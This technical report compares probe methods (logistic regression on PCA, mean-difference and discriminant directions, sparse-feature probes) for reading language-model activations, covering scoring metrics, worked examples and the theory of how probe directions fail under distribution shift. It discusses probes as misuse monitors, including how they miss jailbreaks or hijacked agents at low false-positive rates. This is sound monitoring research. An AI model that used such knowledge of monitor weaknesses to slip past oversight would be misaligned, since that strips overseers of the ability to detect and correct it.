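# Comparing probe methods for reading model internals: logistic regression on PCA, mean-difference directions and sparse-feature probes

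## What probes read and how they are scored

A probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict whether a concept is present in the text the model is processing. The concept can be anything with a yes-or-no label, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is dangerous, or whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page. Researchers train probes to study what a model represents. Developers also use them as alarms that take little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that contributed to misuse probes for the public versions of Gemini.

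There are several ways to fit such a classifier. Given the same internal numbers and the same labels, which probe should one train? Published comparisons disagree. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with simple true and false statements and found that, in larger models, subtracting one class average from the other generalised about as well as logistic regression. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a near tie in most styles of writing, with the class averages ahead by 0.07 in one style. For harmful requests, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) has the opposite order, 0.806 for a learned direction against 0.741 for the class averages. (The medical and harmful-request figures are AUCs, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing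 and 1 is perfect; the definition comes below.)

Some of this must come from the models and the data, but some of it has little to do with the fitting method. The harmful-request experiment started from Latent Guard, an existing monitor that averages a similarity score over all layers of the model and had an AUC of 0.65. Reading one layer with a plain linear score raised the AUC to 0.741, a larger gain than the further 0.065 from using a learned direction. Comparing probes therefore requires knowing what each one reads and how it was scored.

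### Activations, labels and a linear score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of *d* numbers for each token, called an activation, so a text of *n* tokens has *n* activations per layer. In the models that most of these studies use, *d* is a few thousand.

In these models, a token's activation can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. When Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they therefore read only the last token of each prompt, whose activation can depend on the whole prompt. Researchers also choose which layer to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where their ordinary probes did best. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation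 Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

To train a probe, one collects texts and labels them, 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. One runs the texts through the model, stores the activations, and fits the classifier to the stored vectors. The model stays frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change. A linear probe computes

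*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the activation, *w* is a list of *d* weights and *b* is a constant. The logistic function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 if one wants something like a probability. Seen geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations and the score measures how far along it an activation lies. Linear probes on the same activations differ only in how they arrive at *w* and *b*. They are also very cheap, because the model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at six orders of magnitude against using a second language model as the monitor.

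This report compares three families of probe. A **logistic probe** adjusts *w* and *b* to make the training labels as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A PCA-logistic probe first reduces each activation to its coordinates along the *m* directions in which the activations vary most, then fits the regression to those *m* numbers.

A **mean-difference probe** needs no optimisation. Its *w* is the average activation of the positive texts minus the average activation of the negative texts. The closely related discriminant probe corrects this difference for the way activations vary within each class.

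A **sparse-feature probe** is a classifier that takes features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as input instead of the raw activation. The SAE is a separate network that represents an activation as a few active features out of a very large set, and people can often describe a feature in words. The probe uses *k* selected features, where *k* is usually far smaller than the number available.

### From tokens to whole texts

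A label usually applies to a whole text, but the model produces activations for each token, so a probe needs a pooling rule to get from those activations to a single prediction. The rule can use only the last token, take the mean or maximum over tokens, or use attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

A linear probe with mean pooling gives the same result whether the activations are averaged before scoring or each token is scored and the scores are then averaged. The term "max pooling" also covers both orders, but there the results can differ. McKenzie and colleagues score every token and keep the highest score. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens and scores the resulting vector, which may not match any single token's activations.

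Taking the maximum score across tokens also gives a long text more chances to set off a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates a similar effect for software agents that face several checks within one task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks give a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so this figure does not apply directly to them, but a longer text still has a higher chance of a false alarm.

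### Training, validation and test data

Researchers fit *w* and *b* on the training set and use the validation set for every choice that fitting doesn't settle, such as the strength of the penalty, the number of PCA directions or the threshold. They should not use the test set for any of this, because it stands in for unseen data. Even careful researchers sometimes break this rule a little. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they picked their SAEs and values of *k* partly from test scores.

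A distribution shift occurs when the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations that GPT-4o wrote and tested on sources such as medical notes and people's exchanges with chatbots. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then added long documents and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) for testing. They also drew their validation data from a different distribution than the test data, so that the threshold could not be tuned to the test distribution. A ranking of probes on data similar to the training texts may not hold under such a shift.

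### Three metrics, and how two probes swap places

AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻).

There is no threshold in this formula. It measures ranking and nothing else.

Accuracy depends on a threshold τ. The probe labels a text positive if its score exceeds τ, and accuracy is the share of texts it labels correctly. Recall is the share of positives above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives above it. To measure recall at a 1% false-positive rate, one sets τ so that no more than 1% of negatives lie above it, then calculates the share of positives above it. This figure is the relevant one for an alarm on ordinary traffic, where nearly every text is harmless.

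Suppose two probes score 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and both use a threshold of 0. Probe A scores all the positives between 4 and 5, five unusual negatives between 8 and 9, and the other 95 negatives between 1 and 2. Probe B scores 70 positives between 2 and 3 and the other 30 between −2 and −1. It scores 50 negatives between −1 and 0 and the other 50 below −2.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
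| AUC | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0 | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 97.5% | 85% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 0% | 70% |

Probe A has a high AUC because every positive scores above 95 of the 100 negatives. But all its scores are above 0, so it classifies every example as positive and is right half the time. Moving the threshold to 3 fixes this completely. No threshold improves its result in the bottom row, because a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm and five negatives score above every positive, so the probe catches no positives at that rate. Probe B mixes 30 positives in with the negatives, but its other 70 score above every negative. A study could honestly report either probe as better, depending on the metric it used.

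Both faults occur in real systems. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It is not a linear probe, but scoring it raises the same problem. On one task it had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83, because it answered "No" to almost every question but still tended to give "Yes" a relatively higher score when "Yes" was correct. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend AUC.

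A probe can have a high AUC and still miss many positive cases when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on AUC but had lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate, where their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. Gao's monitor for hijacked software agents had an AUC of 0.922 over single attempts. It was also tested on cases made up of ten attempts at the same task. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

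The same threshold rule can also perform differently across probe families when the data changes. Schwarz fitted probes to the same activations from five models and set every threshold by one rule, which should catch about 95% of harmful requests. He then applied those thresholds to 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on matching topics. The mean-difference probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Which result is better depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with blocking a legitimate customer, which AUC does not measure.

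The metrics sometimes agree. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which transfers probes from one model to another, reports the same ranking under AUC and under recall at a 10% false-positive rate, with wider gaps under recall.

Recall at a very low false-positive rate is noisy. With 100 negatives, the threshold depends on only one or two texts. By Gao's formula, certifying a 5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent negatives, and a 1% limit takes at least 299. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a compromise, the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale. Plain AUC seems fairer for testing whether a concept is readable from the activations at all, but it is not enough for evaluating an alarm.

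### What one wants a probe for

All of these metrics evaluate a probe as a detector. Probes can also be used for explanation, in which case it matters whether the classifier can be broken into parts that a person can read and check. Another use is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does.

A probe that classifies statements well may still steer a model poorly. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it classified false statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means that the model's answers did not change, and 1 means that it labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about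 equally well.

High probe accuracy shows that information about the concept can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on tasks for which a given property was of no use, and probes could still recover the property. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form a linear probe cannot detect.

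Some of the accuracy may even come from the probe rather than the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which probes extracted a good deal of information from models with random weights. It also reviews a control by Hewitt and Liang that gives each word a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. Linear probes mostly did badly on the random labels, as one would hope, while non-linear probes often did well.

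Testing whether a model uses a concept requires changing its activations and observing the output. Belinkov describes two studies that did this, with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations, and found that removing a property could have little effect on the model's predictions even when the property was easy to probe for.

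## How mean-difference and logistic directions are related

The AUC of a linear probe depends only on the direction of *w*, because changing *b* or multiplying *w* by a positive number does not change the order of the scores. So if a mean-difference, a discriminant and a logistic probe have different AUCs on the same activations, their directions must differ. Statisticians worked out most of the relations between these directions long before language models existed, and their results give one reason why published comparisons can disagree.

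### Three directions from the same data

With μ₁ and μ₀ for the average activations of the positive and negative texts, the mean difference is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The mean-difference direction is the direction of length 1 along which the two class averages are furthest apart. It does not depend on how widely the activations spread around those averages.

The discriminant direction does. It uses the within-class covariance Σ, a table with *d* rows and *d* columns. To compute it, one subtracts from each activation the average of its own class. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is then the average product of the *i*-th and *j*-th numbers in what is left. The diagonal entries are variances, and the others show which coordinates rise and fall together among texts with the same label. The discriminant direction is

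*w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Fisher proposed the linear discriminant in 1936. It is the direction *w* that maximises (*w* · Δμ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*), the squared gap between the classes' average scores divided by the variance of scores within a class. Here Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance.

Marks and Tegmark describe the same calculation in terms of whitening, which changes coordinates so that, within a class, they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The probe direction is then the ordinary mean difference in the new coordinates. Researchers often standardise activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation but leaving the correlations in place, without thinking of this as part of the probe. Standardising changes the mean-difference probe, because coordinates with small variance then count for more. It doesn't change how the discriminant probe ranks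 texts, because no invertible linear change of coordinates does. Two studies that both report a "mean-difference probe" may therefore have fitted different probes if only one of them standardised its activations.

The logistic probe has no closed formula. Let *z* be +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. Training minimises

*J*(*w*, *b*) = average of log(1 + e^(−*z*(*w* · *x* + *b*))) + (α/2)‖*w*‖²,

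where the average runs over the training texts and α sets the strength of the L2 penalty, the last term. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

α*w* = average of (*y* − *p*)*x*.

Here *y* is the text's label, 0 or 1, and *p* is the probe's predicted probability that the label is 1. So *w* is a weighted sum of the training activations, where each text's weight is the probe's error on it. Texts that the probe classifies confidently and correctly contribute little to the sum.

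When α is very large, the penalty shrinks *w* towards zero and *p* becomes nearly the same for every text. If the penalty doesn't apply to *b*, the right-hand side then approaches a multiple of Δμ, whatever the data. The mean-difference direction is therefore the one logistic regression gives when the penalty is so strong that every text in a class counts equally.

### An example with two coordinates

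Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. Within each class they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, and

Δμ = (2, 0),  Σ = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 4]].

The first coordinate encodes the concept. The second has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own. But within each class the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.75, so when something unrelated to the concept raises the second, the first tends to rise too.

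Take a random positive and a random negative text. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean *w* · Δμ and variance 2*w*ᵀΣ*w*, and AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(*w* · Δμ / √(2*w*ᵀΣ*w*)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The mean-difference probe uses only the first coordinate, and its AUC is Φ(4/√8) ≈ Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92. The discriminant probe's direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, points along (8, −3), and its AUC is Φ(16/√56) ≈ Φ(2.14) ≈ 0.98. The negative weight on the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first.

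Now suppose that the off-diagonal entries are −1.5 in the test data, while both probes and everything else stay the same. The mean-difference probe still has an AUC of 0.92 because it doesn't use the second coordinate. The discriminant probe now adds noise where it used to remove it. Its *w*ᵀΣ*w* rises from 28 to 172 and its AUC falls to 0.81, so the mean-difference probe is now the better of the two.

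The discriminant probe does better than the mean-difference probe only when the off-diagonal entry is above 0.75, half its training value. If the correlation disappears without reversing, the discriminant probe drops to 0.87, below the mean-difference probe.

Such changes can also affect mean-difference probes. The example favors these probes because Δμ has no component along the second coordinate. With Δμ = (2, 1), the mean-difference probe would have an AUC of 0.83 on data like the training set and 0.99 after the change of sign. Its AUC can rise or fall substantially, even though the probe includes no correction tuned to the training correlations.

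### Filters and patterns

The discriminant probe puts a weight of −3 on a coordinate that carries no information about the concept, so its weights don't reliably show where the concept is represented.

Neuroscientists made this mistake with brain recordings when they took large classifier weights as a sign of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) set out to correct it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their examples, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), equally large for both sensors. A surgeon who relied on those weights to locate brain activity could cut in the wrong place. In another example, with Gaussian classes much like the ones above, the uninformative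 channel gets twice the weight of the informative one.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because one applies them to the data to extract the signal. The pattern is how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. A good filter has to pick up the signal and also suppress everything else, and the second task pulls it away from the pattern. For a single linear probe, the conversion is short: multiply the filter by the covariance of the data. In the two-coordinate example, Σ(8, −3) = (3.5, 0), which points along Δμ again. (This uses the within-class covariance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the covariance of all the activations together gives another multiple of the same direction.)

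Marks and Tegmark make a similar argument for mean-difference probes, which they call mass-mean probes. They consider a model that represents truth along a direction θ_t and another feature along θ_f, where the two directions are not perpendicular and the other feature varies independently of truth. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from θ_f to reduce the interference. In the mean difference, the other feature cancels because it contributes equally to both class averages, leaving θ_t. They suspect that such overlap is typical because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap.

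Marks and Tegmark present the tilt as a weakness of logistic regression. It is a weakness for finding θ_t, but it is desirable for detection on data like the training data. Their experiments reflect this. They used the discriminant version of their probe when the test statements came from the training dataset, and the plain mean difference on all other datasets. Their mass-mean accuracies therefore come from two different probes.

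The argument also depends on the other feature being independent of truth in the training set. If it is more common among true statements, then Δμ = *a*θ_t + *c*θ_f with *c* > 0, and the mean difference points partly along the wrong feature. Marks and Tegmark suggest that "close association" could be such a feature. Beijing and China are closely associated, for example, and among statements that a city is in some country, the closely associated pairs tend to be the true ones. When the statements are negated, those pairs tend to be the false ones. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to a statement showed the same reversal, with a correlation with truth of 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones.

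Training on both kinds of statement lets the unwanted contributions partly cancel. Training on the plain statements alone may leave no way to remove them, since no fitting method can separate two features that coincide throughout the training set. For any distribution, the covariance between the activations and the label is a positive multiple of Δμ, so the mean difference is always the pattern of the label. Whether it is also the pattern of the concept depends on how the texts were collected.

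*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also recommends the pattern when the goal is to specify a concept. It models an activation as a combination of an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise, and defines a one-parameter family of directions running from the linear probe to the difference of means. On Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the difference of means. Waterbirds is a single dataset built around a misleading correlation, so this result is weak evidence about cases where the training correlations persist.

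### The penalty moves a probe between the two ends

With Gaussian classes, equal covariances and unlimited data, an unpenalised logistic probe has the same direction as the discriminant probe. Marks and Tegmark prove this by whitening, but Bayes' rule gives it too. Each class's log-density contains the quadratic term −½*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*. The covariances are equal, so this term cancels when one subtracts, leaving

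log [Pr(*y* = 1 | *x*) / Pr(*y* = 0 | *x*)] = (Σ⁻¹Δμ) · *x* + constant.

The true log-odds are therefore a linear score with weights Σ⁻¹Δμ, and logistic regression recovers them because they are linear. As printed, Marks and Tegmark's theorem fixes the length of *w* at 1, but the length must be free for this result to hold, because fixing it acts much like a penalty. In this setting, no score, linear or not, has a higher AUC than the true log-odds.

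Sadeghi and Becker connect the discriminant to the mean difference with a single parameter:

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ,

where *I* is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the discriminant direction, provided that Σ has an inverse. As λ grows, λ*I* swamps Σ, the correction for correlations fades, and *w*_λ turns towards Δμ. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to a featureless one with the same total variance. Raw values of λ can't be compared between models: τ was about 0.01 in the layer they used of LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

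In the two-coordinate example τ is 2.5, and the family runs like this:

| λ | Direction | AUC, correlation as in training | AUC, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (8, −3) | 0.984 | 0.806 |
| 2.5 (= τ) | (13, −3) | 0.975 | 0.847 |
| 10 (= 4τ) | (28, −3) | 0.952 | 0.887 |
| very large (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Moving from 0 to τ loses 0.009 if the correlation persists and gains 0.041 if it reverses. That looks worthwhile, though the size of the loss and gain depends on the numbers in the example.

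In the Gaussian case, the direction of a penalised logistic probe belongs to the same family. With the best *b* for each *w*, the average loss depends on *w* only through the gap *w* · Δμ and the spread *w*ᵀΣ*w*. Adding a penalty of strength α and setting the gradient to zero gives (*c*Σ + α*I*)*w* ∝ Δμ for some positive number *c*, which is the direction *w*_λ with λ = α/*c*. Under these assumptions, the penalty strength determines how far the logistic direction is from the mean difference, so a paper that compares the two without reporting α doesn't fully specify the logistic direction.

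Sadeghi and Becker also measured which directions in the family best detected truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In their main runs, the best AUC on held-out texts came at values of λ between 0.3τ and 3τ, so neither the mean difference nor the nearly unshrunk discriminant was the best detector. The held-out texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, which is when a correction for correlations should help. For steering, they found that directions nearer the mean difference worked better.

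### Fewer examples than dimensions

So far Σ has been the true covariance. In practice one estimates it from *n* texts, and when *n* is smaller than *d* the estimated matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. Each text supplies one deviation from its class average, and because the deviations in each class sum to zero, all the deviations together span at most *n* − 2 dimensions. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,098 perpendicular directions, although the true variance in those directions may be large.

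The two common repairs lead to very different probes. One is to add a tiny λ. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ shrinks, *w*_λ tends to the part of Δμ that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations. All training texts of a class get exactly the same score along this direction, which looks like perfect separation but is an artefact of having too few texts. The other repair is the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ where the estimated variance is above zero and discards everything else, so its direction lies entirely inside the span. The two directions are at right angles, but either could appear in a paper as "linear discriminant analysis".

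The constant λ is easy to overlook. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fits mean-difference, discriminant and logistic probes to a language model's activations, and uses a λ of 10⁻⁶ for the discriminant probe. On activations with an average variance of 0.01, as in Sadeghi and Becker's LLaMA layer, this λ would be a ten-thousandth of τ, which is almost no shrinkage.

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) shows that the discriminant rule can fail when it uses the pseudoinverse. For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the rule's worst-case error tends to one half, or chance, when the number of variables grows faster than the number of examples. This holds even if nearly degenerate covariances are excluded and the classes stay a fixed distance apart. The proof uses the simplest case, where the true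 covariance is the identity. The sample's deviations then span a random subspace, which contains hardly any of Δμ when it has few dimensions compared with the whole space.

Adding a tiny λ keeps the part of Δμ that the pseudoinverse discards, so the theorem doesn't directly apply in that case. The theorem also describes a limit, whereas a probe with 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates has about four coordinates per text.

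Bickel and Levina compare this rule with naive Bayes, which keeps the variances but sets all correlations to zero. Naive Bayes is nearly the same as a mean-difference probe on standardised activations. Its worst-case error stays below one half if the correlations are not too extreme. Let *K* be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If the means and covariance are known, ignoring correlations multiplies the number inside Φ by at least 2√*K*/(1 + *K*). In the two-coordinate example *K* is 7, which gives a factor of 0.66. This equals the ratio of 1.41 to 2.14, so the example is the worst case for naive Bayes at that *K*. For a leukaemia dataset with a *K* of about 30, the guaranteed factor is only 0.35, but naive Bayes did much better there than the discriminant. Poor estimates of a large covariance matrix can increase the error more than ignoring the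 correlations does.

Mean differences have estimation errors too. Fan and Fan, following up this work, showed that even the rule that ignores correlations can do as badly as guessing, because small errors in the estimated class averages add up over many coordinates. If all coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and *n* texts are split evenly between the classes, the error in the estimated Δμ has a squared length of about 4*d*/*n*. With *d* = 4,096, 128 texts per class and a true Δμ of length 4, the error has length about 8, twice that of the true Δμ. A probe along the true Δμ would then have an AUC of 0.998, while one along the estimated Δμ would have about 0.90. With 512 texts per class, the estimated direction would have an AUC of about 0.98.

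When there are no more texts than dimensions, and no coincidences such as duplicate activations, some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no minimum loss, because once every training text is on the correct side, making *w* longer always lowers the loss. The length of *w* grows without limit, and only its direction can converge.

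In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when the classes are linearly separable, gradient descent moves the logistic direction toward the maximum-margin separator, the one whose distance to the nearest training text is as large as possible. As *w* grows, each text's error shrinks exponentially with its score, so the texts nearest the boundary soon outweigh all the others in the gradient. Early in training, all texts count about equally, and if *w* starts at zero and the classes are balanced, the first step is exactly along Δμ.

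Soudry and colleagues report a result of Rosset and colleagues that adding a penalty and shrinking it to zero leads to the same separator. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows more generally that if either gradient descent or the regularization path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. Training for longer therefore has much the same effect as weakening the penalty.

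Few probes reach the maximum-margin direction. The loss falls as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, but the error in the direction shrinks only as 1/log *t*. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth of its value after 1,000 steps would take 10³⁰ steps. The theorem covers only plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can converge to a different direction. Treating *b* as one more weight also changes the limit slightly. Marks and Tegmark use the maximum-margin limit to explain why logistic regression tilts, so a probe with a moderate penalty, or one that stopped training early, should tilt less than their explanation suggests.

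The maximum-margin separator and the discriminant with λ approaching zero usually have different directions. They coincide when every training text lies on the margin. Otherwise, texts far from the boundary don't affect the maximum-margin direction, while every text affects the discriminant through the averages and the covariance.

### What the theory leaves open

These relationships give little guidance on which probe to use on a given set of activations. The discriminant direction is optimal when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, but real activations are not Gaussian. When Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-7B's activations for statements comparing two numbers, the points clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". A single Gaussian poorly fits a class made up of several clusters. If the covariances differ between classes, the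 true log-odds contain a quadratic term, and no linear score is optimal.

Belrose and colleagues proved, without any such assumption, a theorem that Marks and Tegmark restate: if the two class averages are equal, no linear probe, whether fitted by logistic regression or mean difference, achieves a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Δμ is a good direction when it is nonzero. A concept may also not lie along a single direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that this is why adding a single direction changes some behaviours unreliably.

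Nobody knows in advance which correlations will hold in the test data. In the two-coordinate example, the better choice depended on whether the off-diagonal entry in the test data was above or below 0.75. More training texts would improve the estimate of the training value, 1.5, but would give no information about the test value. A large validation set from the same source would favour λ = 0, which does worst if the correlation reverses.

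## What PCA does before logistic regression

An L2 penalty limits how much weight a logistic probe can put on directions in which activations barely vary. Principal component analysis (PCA) removes most of those directions before fitting. It finds the direction along which training activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the principal components.

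### The procedure

One subtracts the training average μ from every activation and computes the components from the training set alone. Let *U* be the matrix whose *m* rows are the top components, each of length 1. The new coordinates of an activation are

*z* = *U*(*x* − μ),

and logistic regression on *z* gives *m* weights *v* and a constant *c*. One repeats this for several values of *m* and keeps the value that does best on the validation set.

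Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, give the formula for turning the result back into an ordinary probe. The score is *v* · *U*(*x* − μ) + *c*, which equals *w* · *x* + *b* with

*w* = *U*ᵀ*v*,  *b* = *c* − *w* · μ.

A logistic regression probe trained on the top *m* principal components is still a single direction in the original space, whatever the value of *m*, and that direction has no weight outside those components.

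Some researchers fix *m* instead of tuning it. Yao and colleagues set it to 64. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) kept 16 of 2,048 dimensions to predict whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, and tried values from 4 to 64 to check that the results did not depend on using 16. Kazei also recomputed the components in each round of cross-validation so that the test questions never influenced them.

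Keeping every PCA component leaves the probe unchanged, because PCA only rotates the coordinates and the L2 penalty depends on the length of the weight vector *w*, which a rotation preserves. If there are fewer training texts (*n*) than dimensions, *n* − 1 components are enough, because the penalised *w* is a weighted sum of centred training activations, which span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Rescaling each component to variance 1 before the regression changes the probe, because the penalty then no longer favours high-variance directions.

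In the two-coordinate example from the last section, with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the first component holds 80% of the variance. It points along (0.47, 0.88), mostly along the coordinate that carries no information about the concept. A probe that keeps only this component has an AUC of 0.62. Keeping both components brings the AUC back to 0.98, and the second component alone gives 0.97.

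Standardising the two coordinates before PCA, as Kazei does with activations, turns the top component towards the informative coordinate and raises its AUC to 0.73.

The gap between the classes affects PCA even though PCA doesn't use the labels. With balanced classes, the variance along a component is the within-class variance plus a quarter of the squared gap between the class averages. A concept that shifts activations a long way can therefore appear among the top components.

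### The first component as the probe

Some methods skip the regression and use the first principal component as the direction. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for steering language models, offers two versions for paired positive and negative texts. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations and runs PCA on the results. The other runs PCA on the difference between the two activations in each pair. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so EasySteer compares the two classes' average projections and flips the direction if the positive class has the lower average.

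These two versions are interchangeable if PCA doesn't centre the differences first, but PCA routines usually do. Centring subtracts the average difference, Δμ, which all the pairs share, and leaves only how the differences vary from pair to pair. Subtracting midpoints avoids this because the two halves of each pair then cancel, so the average is already zero.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which PCA did worse than most baselines, including SAEs, at both detecting concepts and steering. Because this result is about unsupervised directions, it is not much evidence against PCA followed by logistic regression, which can pick out a low-ranked component if *m* is large enough to include it.

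### A hard cut against gradual shrinkage

Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, compare PCA with an L2 penalty for linear regression under squared loss, where the penalised version is called ridge regression. Let λ_*j* be the variance along component *j*. Ridge multiplies the unpenalised weight on that component by

λ_*j* / (λ_*j* + λ).

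At λ = 1, a component with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight, one with variance 1 keeps half, and one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. PCA with its cut-off at λ keeps the first two weights in full and sets the third to zero.

Dhillon and colleagues prove that the risk of PCA regression, meaning its expected excess squared error, is never more than four times that of ridge with the same λ. They compare the two methods' errors on each component. When PCA keeps a component, its error comes from estimating the weight from noisy labels. Ridge keeps at least half of that weight, so it has at least a quarter of that error. When PCA drops a component, its error comes from losing all the signal there. Ridge shrinks the weight by more than half, so it has at least a quarter of that error too.

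Ridge, however, can do worse than PCA by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose one strong component carries all the signal and thousands of weaker ones carry none. With a small penalty, ridge fits noise in the weak components, but a large penalty shrinks the weight on the strong one. PCA can keep the strong component whole and drop the rest.

The guarantee holds only when the cut-off matches λ, and a study that fixes *m* at 16 or 64 may put the cut-off far above any λ that validation would choose. The theorem is also for squared loss, not logistic loss. It measures error on the same inputs with fresh label noise, so it doesn't apply to distribution shift. A factor of four is large enough to reverse most published rankings.

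### Why low-variance directions are risky, and when they matter

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that a regression probe with no penalty, fitted without dropping low-variance components, ends up relying on noise in the directions where activations vary least. The weight on component *j* is its covariance with the target divided by λ_*j* + λ, where λ_*j* is the component's variance and λ is the penalty. Even if the component has nothing to do with the target, the covariance in a sample of *n* texts is typically about σ√(λ_*j*/*n*), where σ is the target's standard deviation. With λ = 0, the weight is then about σ/√(*n*λ_*j*), which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks.

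They tested this by predicting people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations on 8,000 prompts, with 80% used for training and 20% held out. The unpenalised probe's squared error was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while a ridge probe's error was 0.27 and 0.28. For 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero.

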